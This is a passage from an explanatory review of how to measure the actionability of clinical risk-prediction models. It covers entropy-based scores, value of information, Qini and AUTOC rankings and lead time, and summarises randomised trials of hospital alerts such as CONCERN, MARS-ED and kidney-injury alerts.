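Ehrmann and colleagues use the example of a critically ill patient with a fever. For each patient in a test set, researchers need two sets of probabilities over the same list of diagnoses, one from the model and one from clinicians. They could get the second by asking a sample of clinicians to assess the cases. The gain for one patient is

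Δˢ = H_c − H_m, with H_c = −Σ p_c(s | o) log p_c(s | o) and H_m = −Σ p_m(s | o) log p_m(s | o)

Here s is a possible diagnosis, o is everything known about the patient, and the subscripts stand for clinician and model. The average gain over all patients is the model's actionability at the diagnosis stage. (At one point the paper gives the difference as model minus reference, but its formulas subtract the model's entropy, so a positive score means less uncertainty.)

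Suppose a clinician thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's fever is caused by an infection, a 30% chance that it is caused by cancer and a 20% chance that it is a reaction to a drug. A model gives 90%, 5% and 5%.

- Clinician: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.49 bits
- Model: 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.57 bits

The gain is 0.92 bits.

The second half of the measure concerns treatment. Let p*(s′ | s, a) be the chance that a patient in state s ends up in state s′ after treatment a, and let π(a | s) be the chance that the clinician, or the model, chooses that treatment. The probabilities of each future state are then

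p_c(s′ | s) = Σₐ p*(s′ | s, a) π_c(a | s) and p_m(s′ | s) = Σₐ p*(s′ | s, a) π_m(a | s)

and the gain, Δᵃ, is again the entropy of the clinician's distribution minus the entropy of the model's.

The journal prints the model's entropy as −Σ p₀ log p_m, where p₀ is the clinicians' distribution. Ehrmann and colleagues describe comparing the entropies of two separate distributions, so they evidently meant −Σ p_m log p_m. If someone copies the printed formula, no model can score above zero, because that quantity is never smaller than the clinicians' own entropy.

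Suppose one antibiotic regimen clears an infection in 60% of patients and another in 90%, and clinicians choose each half the time. Then 75% of patients recover, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.81 bits. If a model always recommends the better regimen, 90% recover and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so the corrected formula gives a gain of 0.34 bits.

### What the measure rewards

The table gives the diagnosis score for several models of the patient with a fever, assuming that doctors treat the likeliest diagnosis.

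| Model's probabilities (infection, cancer, drug reaction) | Gain in bits | Effect on treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.92 | None, because the clinician would treat an infection anyway |
| 5%, 90%, 5% | 0.92 | Changes to cancer |
| 20%, 50%, 30% | 0 | Changes to cancer |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.49 | None |

If the patient has an infection, the second model is badly wrong, but it scores as well as the first. The last model could give every patient the same answer.

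Ehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that a model may reduce entropy but "just be confidently wrong". They note that a model that always assigns 100% probability to a single diagnosis will look more actionable than a better model that spreads its probabilities. They also accept that greater certainty may not change what anyone does.

They add that a useful model can increase uncertainty. If a screening model raises a patient's chance of a disease from 1% to 30%, the entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.88 bits, so the model scores −0.80 for the patient it may have helped most. But the measure averages over patients, which reduces this problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have the disease, and the model correctly gives 200 patients a 30% risk and the other 9,800 a risk of 0.4%. The small gains for the 9,800 outweigh the losses for the 200, and the average score is about 0.026 bits. It would be negative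 if the test set contained only flagged patients, or if clinicians had wrongly ruled the disease out.

That example has a different problem, which Ehrmann and colleagues don't discuss. When 1% of patients have a disease, there are only 0.08 bits of uncertainty to remove, so even a perfect test can't score above 0.08, however deadly the disease is. A model that helps with a common, harmless condition can easily score ten times as much.

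The treatment half of the measure has a more serious flaw, because entropy doesn't depend on which outcome is the good one. A model that always recommended a regimen that clears the infection in only 10% of patients would also gain 0.34 bits. One that always recommended a fatal treatment would gain 0.81 bits, the highest possible score, because the outcome would be certain. A model that found a treatment that raised survival from 20% to 50% would score −0.28 bits. Ehrmann and colleagues come close to making this point when they note that nobody may be able to change a more certain future, and they call their choice to measure future states arbitrary.

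Doctors raised a similar objection in 1990. *Fifty years of Shannon information theory in assessing the accuracy and agreement* (Casagrande, Fabris and Girometti, 2022) describes a paper from that year by Asch and colleagues about a test that raises a patient's chance of disease from 10% to 90%. Entropy is the same at both probabilities, so the test seems to have given no information, but no patient would be indifferent between the two. Asch and colleagues proposed using the change in probability instead, and drew harsh criticism. Part of the answer is again that information theory averages over every result a test can give, including negative ones. Another part is relative entropy, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones and is about 2.5 bits for this patient. Benish (2020) covers both in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic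 Testing*, and points out that these measures work with several diseases at once, which sensitivity and specificity do not handle easily.

### An early filter

Because of the problems they acknowledge, Ehrmann and colleagues propose the measure only as a filter for teams with hundreds of versions of a model, particularly models that choose between several diagnoses in places like intensive care. A version that passes would be tested for calibration and then for net benefit, which they call the best single measure of clinical usefulness.

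Applying the filter first is a weakness, because it can discard a good model before anyone calculates its net benefit. The filter also favours overconfident models, since a team can raise any model's score by pushing its probabilities towards 0 and 100% without adding information. Checking calibration first would prevent this. If the clinicians' and the model's probabilities are both calibrated, and the model uses everything the clinicians know, the average fall in entropy is the information the model adds, which can't be negative.

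A team that knows each patient's final diagnosis could also use the log loss, a standard measure that is higher when a forecast gave the true diagnosis a lower probability. The model's score is the clinician's loss minus its own. If a patient has an infection and the clinician gave that a 50% probability, the clinician's loss is 1 bit. A model that gave it 90% has a loss of 0.15 bits and scores 0.85, while a model that gave it 5% has a loss of 4.32 bits and scores −3.32.

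### Has anyone used it?

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have calculated the measure as Ehrmann and colleagues defined it, with real clinicians' probabilities as the reference. One obstacle is that hospitals don't record how likely a doctor thought each diagnosis was, so researchers would have to collect these estimates specially.

*Entropy removal of medical diagnostics* (He, Chong and colleagues, 2024) is the most closely related work. It cites Ehrmann and colleagues, but compares a test's results with the true diagnosis instead of comparing a model with a clinician. It uses published counts of true and false positives and negatives to calculate the share of uncertainty that each of 623 diagnostic tools removes. For a collapsed lung, a chest ultrasound removes 82% and an X-ray taken lying down removes 41%. Using a share avoids the low ceiling for rare diseases. But the share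 closely follows existing summaries of accuracy (its correlation with the logarithm of the diagnostic odds ratio is 0.91), so it gives little guidance on what to do with a result.

He and colleagues also divide the uncertainty a test removes by the test's cost. Per dollar, a chest X-ray removes 1.28% of the uncertainty about lung cancer and a low-dose CT scan removes 0.27%, so they conclude that X-rays are more cost-effective for screening. But in the National Lung Screening Trial, which reported in 2011, people screened with low-dose CT had 20% fewer lung cancer deaths than people screened with X-rays. The measure doesn't account for this benefit, because finding a tumour while surgeons can still cure it removes no more uncertainty than finding it too late.

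Developers of medical chatbots use the same idea to choose the next question. The system in *CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis* (2024) asks about whichever symptom would most reduce the entropy of its list of diagnoses. *EvoClinician* (2026) describes a version that divides the fall in entropy by the cost of the question or test, though its grader only approximates this. Neither paper treats the fall in entropy as a measure of whether the diagnosis helps.

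### The value of information

Decision theory has an older way to decide what a piece of information is worth: ask how much better one can choose with it. If M is the information and a is an action, its value is

VOI(M) = E[maxₐ E(payoff | M, a)] − maxₐ E(payoff | a)

The first term is the average payoff when the decision-maker sees M before choosing, and the second is the payoff from the best choice made without seeing M.

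Suppose the right treatment for the patient with a fever is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. The model that gives infection 90% is worth nothing here, because the clinician would have treated an infection anyway. The model that gives infection 20%, cancer 50% and the third diagnosis 30% gains no bits. But if its probabilities are right, switching from treating infection to treating cancer raises the chance of the right treatment from 20% to 50%, so the prediction is worth 0.3.

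Liu and colleagues' action value is a form of value of information, except that it compares the best use of a measurement with doing nothing instead of with the best choice without the measurement. The two values are equal when help costs 0.2 per student, because doing nothing is then the best choice without a forecast. If help costs 0.1, tutoring everyone would give the college with 1,600 students a net gain of 300 − 160 = 140. With a perfect forecast, it would tutor only the 700 who will leave, for a net gain of 300 − 70 = 230. The forecast's action value is 230/1,600, or 0.144, but only (230 − 140)/1,600, or 0.056, comes from knowing who will leave.

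This candidate is the closest to what actionability means here, but it also requires the most knowledge. It depends on knowing how every action affects every kind of person, what each action costs and how much each outcome is worth.

Clinicians can supply some of the information needed to measure actionability. *Aiming for Relevance* (Eini-Porat, Eytan and Shalit, 2024) describes measures for models that predict vital signs in intensive care, based on utility curves from earlier interviews with clinicians who work there. An ordinary error measure treats a 10-point mistake in blood pressure the same whether the patient is healthy or close to shock. The new measures give more weight to departures from the normal range and to changes in trend. Neural networks trained to do well on them became good at predicting clinically significant events. However, the utility curves put a value on predictions,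 not on the treatments that might follow.

### Whether a score sorts people by benefit

When an institution has one kind of help and too few places, it needs to know whether its score puts the people who benefit most at the top. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, developed a family of measures for this. Let u be the share of people who get help, starting from the top of the list. Then

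TOC(u) = average effect among the top share u − average effect among everyone

TOC stands for targeting operator characteristic. It is zero at every u if the score is unrelated to benefit. There are two common ways to sum it up in one number:

- AUTOC = ∫ TOC(u) du
- Qini coefficient = ∫ u × TOC(u) du

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The Qini curve, which marketing researchers use, plots the total gain from helping more and more people on the list. The Qini coefficient is the area between that curve and the line for choosing people at random.

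In the example of the college with four groups of 100 students, mentoring lowered the chance of leaving by 5, 20, 15 and 2 percentage points, from the highest-risk group to the lowest, an average of 10.5. The table shows how many more students the college keeps under each rule than it would by choosing at random.

| Mentoring places | Highest risk first | Largest benefit first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −5.5 | +9.5 |
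| 200 | +4 | +14 |
| 300 | +8.5 | +8.5 |
| Average over every possible number of places | +1.75 | +8 |

The last row is the Qini coefficient multiplied by the 400 students, and by this measure the risk rule looks slightly better than a lottery. By the AUTOC it looks worse than a lottery, at −0.7 points compared with +5.8 for the benefit rule, because the AUTOC gives much more weight to the first people on the list, whom mentoring hardly helped. A college with 100 places should pay more attention to the AUTOC, or to TOC at 25%. Yadlowsky and colleagues also recommend choosing between the AUTOC and the Qini coefficient on statistical grounds. In their simulations, the AUTOC was better at detecting differences in benefit when only about a tenth of people responded to the treatment, and the Qini coefficient was better when more than half did.

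These measures depend only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use them to compare a risk score, an estimate of benefit and a doctor's rule of thumb. They need data on people who got the help and people who didn't, preferably from a trial. If a trial gives mentoring to half the students at random, researchers can count each mentored student who stays as +2, each unmentored student who stays as −2, and everyone who leaves as 0. One student's number doesn't show whether mentoring helped that student, but the average over any part of the ranked list estimates how much mentoring helped there. Athey and colleagues' comparison of reminders for half the students is one point on a Qini curve.

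Yadlowsky and colleagues applied the AUTOC to two large trials of intensive blood pressure treatment, SPRINT and ACCORD-BP. They tested three rules based on the risk of heart disease and two based on estimated benefit. When a rule had to be fitted to data, they fitted it on one trial and tested it on the other. None of the five rules scored significantly above zero in either trial. The confidence intervals were wide, so the trials may have been too small to show that a rule works, or patients may differ so little in how much they benefit that no ranking could help. Intensive treatment cut the risk of a major cardiovascular event by 25% overall in SPRINT, so these results are no reason to withhold it, but they leave open whether a risk score is a good way to choose who gets it. In a much larger trial of online advertising, Yadlowsky and colleagues found strong evidence that some adverts worked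 better on some people than on others.

### Lead time

Neither entropy nor a ranking reflects when a warning arrives. Lead time, the gap between a warning and the event it warns about, can differ widely between models with similar AUCs. Dana Edelson of the University of Chicago and colleagues compared six early warning scores on nearly 363,000 general-ward stays. Inside Precision Medicine reported that the Epic Deterioration Index had an AUC of 0.81 and a median lead time of one hour at its high-risk threshold. NEWS, a points score that staff can add up by hand, had an AUC of 0.83 and a lead time of eight hours.

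A warning can also arrive too late to give advance notice. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The median lead time was 0 minutes, so about half of the warnings came no earlier than the sepsis itself.

A warning's lead time depends on which event it is measured to. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* measured the time from the updated Epic model's warning to the first sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. The median ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan, although the model ranked patients better at Emory (an AUC of 0.90 compared with 0.82). Four hospitals are too few to show that a better AUC goes with a shorter lead. A long lead could also mean that clinicians at a hospital were slow to recognise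 sepsis, so a model may look more useful, and perhaps be more useful, where care is worse.

More warning time isn't always better. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* (2021) gives the example of a warning about an impending seizure, which leads a doctor to give a short-acting drug. If the warning comes too early, the drug wears off before the seizure, and if it comes too late, there is no time to give the drug. Both warnings still get full credit in ordinary counts of true positives.

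Lead time is only useful if staff can act on it. In Vinnakota and colleagues' example, the team has up to 48 hours' notice that a patient will need a breathing tube, but nothing it can change. A team could therefore also measure modifiability, meaning whether any available action can alter the cause of the risk. The simplest version is a yes or no for each cause, so a college would mark missing calculus as modifiable but not the parents' education. For a whole model, it could be the share of flagged people for whom staff have something to offer, which was about a quarter for Duke's list of patients likely to return to hospital.

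*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, a trial protocol from October 2026, combines the two ideas. The researchers plan to measure how soon patients get particular interventions, such as a critical care consultation or stronger antibiotics, and which patients benefit most from them. These measures are closer to the decision than the time before a cardiac arrest is, but getting an intervention sooner helps only if the intervention works.

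### Asking the people who use the information

Researchers who study explanations of AI decisions have measured actionability with a questionnaire. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, reviewed instruments from other fields, such as one that rates leaflets for patients, and reduced 22 candidate questions to seven. Users rate whether the information:

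- is clear
- explains the reasons for the decision
- fits their circumstances
- is socially appropriate
- lets them correct misunderstandings about their situation
- lets them identify at least one feasible action
- lets them break an action into steps

To test the questionnaire, researchers recruited 165 online workers and gave them made-up cases in which a model had decided on a loan or predicted that an employee would resign. The cases came with three types of explanation. A prototype shows a typical case with the same result, a counterfactual describes what would have to be different for the result to change, and a directive explanation recommends what to do. One group compared pairs of explanations and chose the more actionable one, while the other rated explanations with the questionnaire. The two groups' judgements agreed, and both found directive explanations the most actionable.

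This shows that the questionnaire captures what people mean by actionable, but not that the recommended actions work. Singh and colleagues say they measured perceived actionability, because nobody in the study could act on anything. Their definition also concerns changing the model's decision, not the outcome, as in research on actionable recourse.

*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, from 2025, includes a similar four-point scale on which clinicians rate how actionable an explanation is. It advises against summing this rating with ratings of other qualities, such as coherence, except to get a general impression.

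### What each measure needs

| Measure | What it needs to know | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in entropy | Clinicians' and the model's probabilities for the same list of diagnoses or outcomes | Whether the model is right, which outcomes are good, and whether anyone would act differently |
| Value of information, including action value | What every action does and costs, and how much each outcome is worth | Whether staff would choose the best action |
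| Rank-weighted effects, including the Qini coefficient | Outcomes with and without the help, ideally from a trial | How to choose between several kinds of help, and what they cost |
| Lead time | When the warning came, and when the event or treatment happened | Whether staff can do anything useful in that time |
| Modifiability | Which causes the available actions can change | How much difference changing them makes |
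| Questionnaire | Users' opinions | Whether the action works |

A hospital can usually calculate lead time from its own records, and users can fill in a questionnaire in an afternoon. Measures that depend on what an action achieves are closer to the outcome, but they need a trial or a good causal model.

Ehrmann himself has since moved away from a single number. In February 2026 Vinnakota and colleagues, with Ehrmann as senior author, published a checklist for choosing which clinical problems are worth building a model for. A fall in entropy is now part of the reasoning behind one of its six yes-or-no questions, with no calculation attached. Three of the questions ask whether the problem is hard enough, but not too hard:

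- Can the team describe one decision, and what would count as success, in a sentence?
- Can it measure that success soon enough to judge the decision?
- Are clinicians uncertain, and would a recommendation make them less so?

The other three are about acting on the prediction:

- Is there a definite action, available in time, that could plausibly improve the outcome?
- Would the alert prompt something that staff would not have done anyway?
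- Will there be few enough useless alerts for staff to tolerate?

A model passes only if the team agrees that the answer to every question is yes. One that adjusts a ventilator to reduce deaths within 90 days would fail at an early question, because too much else affects whether a patient is alive by then. One that spots a misplaced breathing tube on an adult's X-ray would fail because staff already do this within minutes. Where the team can't agree, Vinnakota and colleagues suggest showing clinicians sample cases and asking how uncertain they are with and without the model's output. *From explainability to clinical actionability*, the review of AI in hormone diseases, also uses a series of pass-or-fail questions instead of a score, beginning with whether the model has an explicit clinical task, such as screening, diagnosis or choosing a treatment.

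A checklist like this can catch a model that predicts something nobody can treat, which the entropy measure would miss. But the answers are the team's own estimates, and Vinnakota and colleagues offer no evidence yet that models that pass help patients more often than models that fail.

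## What happened when risk scores were tested on real outcomes?

The most direct way to find out whether a risk score helps is to show it to staff for a random selection of people and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. The results are easier to interpret with Zhou's formula for pretrial supervision, in which a score's effect on an outcome is how much it changes what staff do, multiplied by how much that change helps. Some of the scores below barely changed what staff did, others changed it without helping patients, and a few appear to have saved lives.

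### One changed plan in 644

Doctors in the emergency department of Maastricht's university hospital, in the Netherlands, tested a score called RISKINDEX. It uses routine blood tests, age and sex to estimate a patient's chance of dying within 31 days. Van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues (2024) described the plan for a pilot trial in *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED)*, and ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports the results. Doctors saw the score for 644 of 1,303 patients, chosen at random, after assessing each patient and making a preliminary plan.

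RISKINDEX had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for doctors' answers to questions about how worried they were, how ill the patient seemed and whether the patient's death would surprise them. But seeing the RISKINDEX score led doctors to change the treatment plan for only one patient. Forty-five patients died in each group, and admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar.

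The score was higher than doctors expected for 27% of patients and lower for 25%. But a patient's chance of dying within a month doesn't indicate any particular test or treatment, and the doctors who rated the score thought it added little. Even if the one changed plan had saved that patient's life, the score would have lowered the death rate by only 0.16 percentage points.

The trial can't show what doctors would do if they saw the score before making a plan. It also had only about 650 patients in each group, so it was unlikely to detect a difference in deaths unless the score more than halved them.

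### A display on a cardiology ward

Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*, tested a screen that showed how each patient's risk was changing. The trial covered 10,422 stays on an 85-bed heart ward at the University of Virginia. According to the protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, staff saw the display only for patients in certain rooms, and were supposed to chart those patients' scores and mention them on ward rounds. Staff received training but had no rule for what to do about a high score.

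The display made no difference to the main outcome, which covered deaths and emergencies such as cardiac arrests and urgent transfers to intensive care. The scores were still informative, since patients with a large spike in risk stayed in hospital twice as long as others (6.8 days compared with 3.4).

Staff also weakened the trial by moving 11% of patients into or out of the display beds, and they tended to move sicker patients into them. The researchers stopped counting patients who moved, so they lost some of the patients for whom the display might have mattered most. The moves may also mean that staff thought the display was useful.

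### Showing doctors that a nurse is worried

CONCERN, a warning system that learns from nurses' record-keeping, had much better results in its trial without requiring any response to its display. Worried nurses tend to check on a patient more often and write more notes than hospital policy requires. CONCERN turns those patterns into a risk level every hour and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that doctors and nurses see when they log in.

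In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly chose 37 of 74 hospital units in two north-eastern US health systems to get the icon. Policies on when to call for more help stayed the same in all units. The table gives their results for 60,893 hospital stays. The last column compares rates after adjusting for age, other illnesses, time in intensive care and some other differences, so a figure below 1 means fewer events or shorter stays with CONCERN.

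| | CONCERN units | Other units | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 0.64 |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 0.93 |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 1.25 |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.91 |

(The paper says stays were 11.2% shorter, but its own averages and ratio give about 8.6%.)

NEJM Journal Watch calculates from the unadjusted death rates that hospitals would need to use CONCERN for 250 patients to prevent one death. That figure may be too favourable because the units without CONCERN included 12 intensive care units, compared with 9 among the units with it, and patients in intensive care are more likely to die. The adjusted ratio accounts for this difference.

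Part of the difference in deaths could also come from how Rossetti and colleagues counted them. They followed each patient only until the first bad event, so the deaths in the table don't include patients who died after an emergency transfer to intensive care. CONCERN increased these transfers, which could have moved some deaths out of the count. At the rates in the other units, the CONCERN units would have had about 314 deaths and 447 emergency transfers, but they had 181 and 505. Even if all 58 extra transferred patients had died, this would explain less than half of the difference of 133 deaths.

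Yang and colleagues warned that a model may only repeat what a clinician already suspects. CONCERN is designed to repeat a nurse's suspicion, because the doctor may not know about it. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Sarah Rossetti credits the system with making nurses' instincts visible to the whole team. Doctors who know that a nurse is worried can respond, for example by examining the patient or arranging a transfer. The rise in transfers fits this explanation, though the trial didn't test it.

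### A warning from an electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, records the heart's electrical activity and is one of the most common hospital tests. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a model that uses ECGs to predict death from any cause. The trial covered 15,965 patients of 39 physicians in Taiwan. For randomly selected patients, the physician received the model's report, plus a warning message if the predicted risk was very high. About 10% of hospital and emergency patients score above the threshold for a warning.

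Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 4.3% of the others. The rate of death was 17% lower in the alert group (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), though the interval only just excludes no effect. The reduction came mainly from patients with high-risk ECGs, whose rate of death was 31% lower.

These figures imply a large effect on the flagged patients, who probably numbered about 800 in each group. If they account for the whole difference of roughly 56 deaths, the alert prevented one death for every 14 patients it flagged. Deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2% among these patients, which would explain only about a third of the difference. The warning didn't name a treatment. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, but Lin and colleagues write that they still don't know exactly how the alert reduced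 deaths. Some of the researchers could profit from sales of the algorithm outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

An independent repeat of the trial would be valuable. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 systematic review, includes no other randomised trial whose main result was a reduction in deaths.

Another trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, used ECGs to find hospital patients whose hearts might be pumping weakly. The next step was much clearer in this trial, because an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, can confirm the problem. But the alerts didn't lead doctors to scan more patients. In the alert group, 17.1% had the scan, compared with 17.3% of the others, and deaths didn't differ significantly either (4.3% and 4.5%).

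### Alerts about failing kidneys

Two trials at Yale New Haven Health, a hospital system in the north-eastern United States, tested alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden drop in how well the kidneys filter blood. The alerts detect an injury that has already begun rather than predict an outcome, but the trials still tested how a warning affects care and outcomes.

In the first trial, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin et al., 2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals to an alert or usual care. The alert appeared whenever a doctor or other prescriber opened the patient's record, and agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis silenced it for 48 hours. It linked to ready-made orders for low-risk tests. For patients in the usual-care group, the system recorded the alert without showing it to anyone.

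Care changed a little. Doctors ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% of the others, and recorded the kidney injury for 70% of the alert group and 63% of the others. But the main outcome, which combined worsening injury, dialysis and death within 14 days, was about as common with the alert (21.3%) as without it (20.9%).

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 patients (15.6%) in the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 33 (8.6%) in the other group. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with the alert, a difference that could be due to chance. Before alerts started at the non-teaching hospitals, Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but they thought of dividing them by teaching status only after seeing the results. This makes the finding less certain, though the difference in deaths is too large to dismiss.

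The changes in care that the researchers measured didn't seem to explain the deaths. In Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), F. Perry Wilson, who led the trial, asked whether doctors gave too much fluid or became distracted, but said, "We don't have one clear culprit." Ethics boards had let the researchers enrol patients without consent, partly because the alert seemed unlikely to affect anyone's welfare.

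### An alert that recommended an action

The alert in the second trial prompted doctors to do something more specific: stop a drug that might make a patient's kidney injury worse. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) studied 5,060 patients who had a kidney injury and were taking at least one of three kinds of these drugs.

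| Drug | Stopped within a day, with alert | Stopped within a day, without |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers | 82% | 79% |
| Blood pressure drugs that act on the renin-angiotensin system | 71% | 62% |
| Proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid | 22% | 17% |

Worsening injury, dialysis or death occurred in 23.1% of patients with the alert and 25.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

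The reasons for such a small effect may differ among the three drugs. Most doctors already stopped the painkillers without the alert, so it could change little. The alert changed doctors' behaviour most with the blood pressure drugs, but patients did not benefit. Wilson and colleagues suspect that stopping these drugs has both good and bad effects on the kidneys, which may cancel out.

Only patients on proton pump inhibitors clearly did better, with bad outcomes in 27% of those in the alert group and 31% of the rest. Stopping the drug can't explain much of that difference, because the alert led only about 5 in 100 more patients to stop. Their risk would have had to fall by an average of 80 percentage points to lower the overall rate by 4 points. The researchers estimated that stopping the drug accounted for about 11% of the benefit. The rest may come from other care that the alert prompted,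 or the result may be due to chance.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a wider review of 13 studies with 41,837 patients, found the same pattern for deaths. Alerts changed practice, for example by reducing the use of anti-inflammatory painkillers, but didn't lower mortality. They were, however, associated with a lower risk of the kidney injury getting worse.

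### MRI scans for women at high risk

The Swedish ScreenTrustMRI trial tested supplemental MRI, an action that clearly follows from a high risk score. MRI can find many of the breast cancers that mammograms miss, but the equipment is expensive and trained staff are scarce, as Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Salim and colleagues used a model called AISmartDensity to choose women whose mammograms had looked normal but whose risk of cancer was high.

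*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports the main results of a trial, which were published in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026. The trial compared high-risk women who were assigned an MRI scan with those who weren't, 1,315 in all. Over 27 months, "early detection failure" was more than five times as common without MRI (26.1 per 1,000 women) as with it (4.8 per 1,000). The term covers cancers that appear between screenings, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm, and cancers that have reached the lymph nodes.

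If the two groups were about the same size, these rates amount to around 20 women in the whole trial, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The trial measured how early doctors found cancers, and it is too soon to know whether fewer women will die.

Every woman in the trial had a high score, and chance decided who got an MRI. The trial therefore shows that MRI helps the women the model selected, but not that the model selects better than another method would. Fredrik Strand and colleagues, who ran the trial, compared it with DENSE, an earlier trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breast tissue. MRI prevented 19.4 cancers between screenings per 1,000 women in the Swedish trial, and 4.1 in DENSE. The difference is encouraging, but the women in the two trials may have differed in other ways. A direct test would have a fixed number of MRI places and decide at random whether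 to fill them using the model or breast density.

### Warnings about students

Wisconsin's public schools have used a statewide system to predict which students will drop out. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues evaluated it with nearly a decade of data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). The predictions accurately sorted students by risk. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the analysis couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

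Perdomo and colleagues also argue that the state could target help just as well by choosing schools instead of scoring individual students, because students who drop out are concentrated in certain schools and districts.

At Georgia State University, students in the trial's advising programme graduated at a rate 7 percentage points higher than the control group's. The risk flags were only one part of the programme, so nobody can tell from this result how much they contributed.

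Georgia State was the only one of the eleven colleges with significant gains. It may have run the programme better, or it may have been lucky. Even if the programme had no effect at any college, there would be about a 24% chance that at least one of the eleven would show a statistically significant gain on a given outcome.

### Evidence from hospitals that didn't randomise

Many hospitals start using a warning score without a trial, so researchers must find a fair comparison afterwards. In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a Stanford team studied the Epic Deterioration Index, one of the six warning scores in the comparison of lead times. When a patient's score crossed a threshold, the system alerted the nurse and doctor, who followed a joint procedure.

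The team used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups are probably much alike except for the alert, so a sudden change in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the alert. According to Inside Precision Medicine's *AI tool can predict hospitalized patients at risk of deterioration*, the risk of emergency outcomes was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. This estimate applies to patients near the threshold and may not hold for much sicker patients.

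The Stanford study's outcome is also hard to interpret because it counted escalations in care as bad. In the CONCERN trial, emergency transfers to intensive care rose while deaths fell, and Rossetti and colleagues think the earlier transfers helped. If an alert changes how readily staff call for help, the number of calls partly measures what staff did.

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, went further than Stanford and used the same index to automatically call the rapid response team, a group of staff who go to patients who are getting worse. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, reports that the team was called more often and fewer patients died. The hospitals didn't assign the alerts at random, so other changes could explain some of the fall in deaths.

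Two studies from South Korea looked at warnings of cardiac arrest, when the heart stops. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* covers 164,761 admissions to three hospitals that introduced a model at different times. Cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% and deaths in hospital by 15%. The staggered starts help separate the model's effect from general trends, but each hospital may have made other changes when it introduced the model.

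The comparison in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* is much weaker. Of 2,906 patients who triggered an alert, staff reassessed or treated 1,409 within 24 hours, and the rest were the control group. Cardiac arrests were about half as common among patients staff attended to (1.06% compared with 2.07%). But staff chose whom to attend to, and a patient whose heart stopped before anyone could respond might have ended up in the control group. Either problem could make an ineffective alert look effective.

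### Does a specified response make the difference?

A common explanation for these mixed results is that a score helps only if it comes with a specified response. Wilson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the most successful kidney alerts gave doctors specific information they could act on. They cite NINJA, a children's programme whose alerts about harmful drugs led to better outcomes. The explanation also fits Zhou's formula, since staff who know what to do should be more likely to act differently.

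The table sorts the results by whether the system specified a response. It includes the non-randomised studies from Stanford and RWJBarnabas.

| | Better outcomes | No clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Response specified | Breast MRI, Georgia State advising, Stanford, RWJBarnabas | Alerts to stop drugs (2023), the other ten colleges |
| Response left to staff | ECG mortality alert, CONCERN | MARS-ED, cardiology display, Wisconsin, first kidney alert (2021) |

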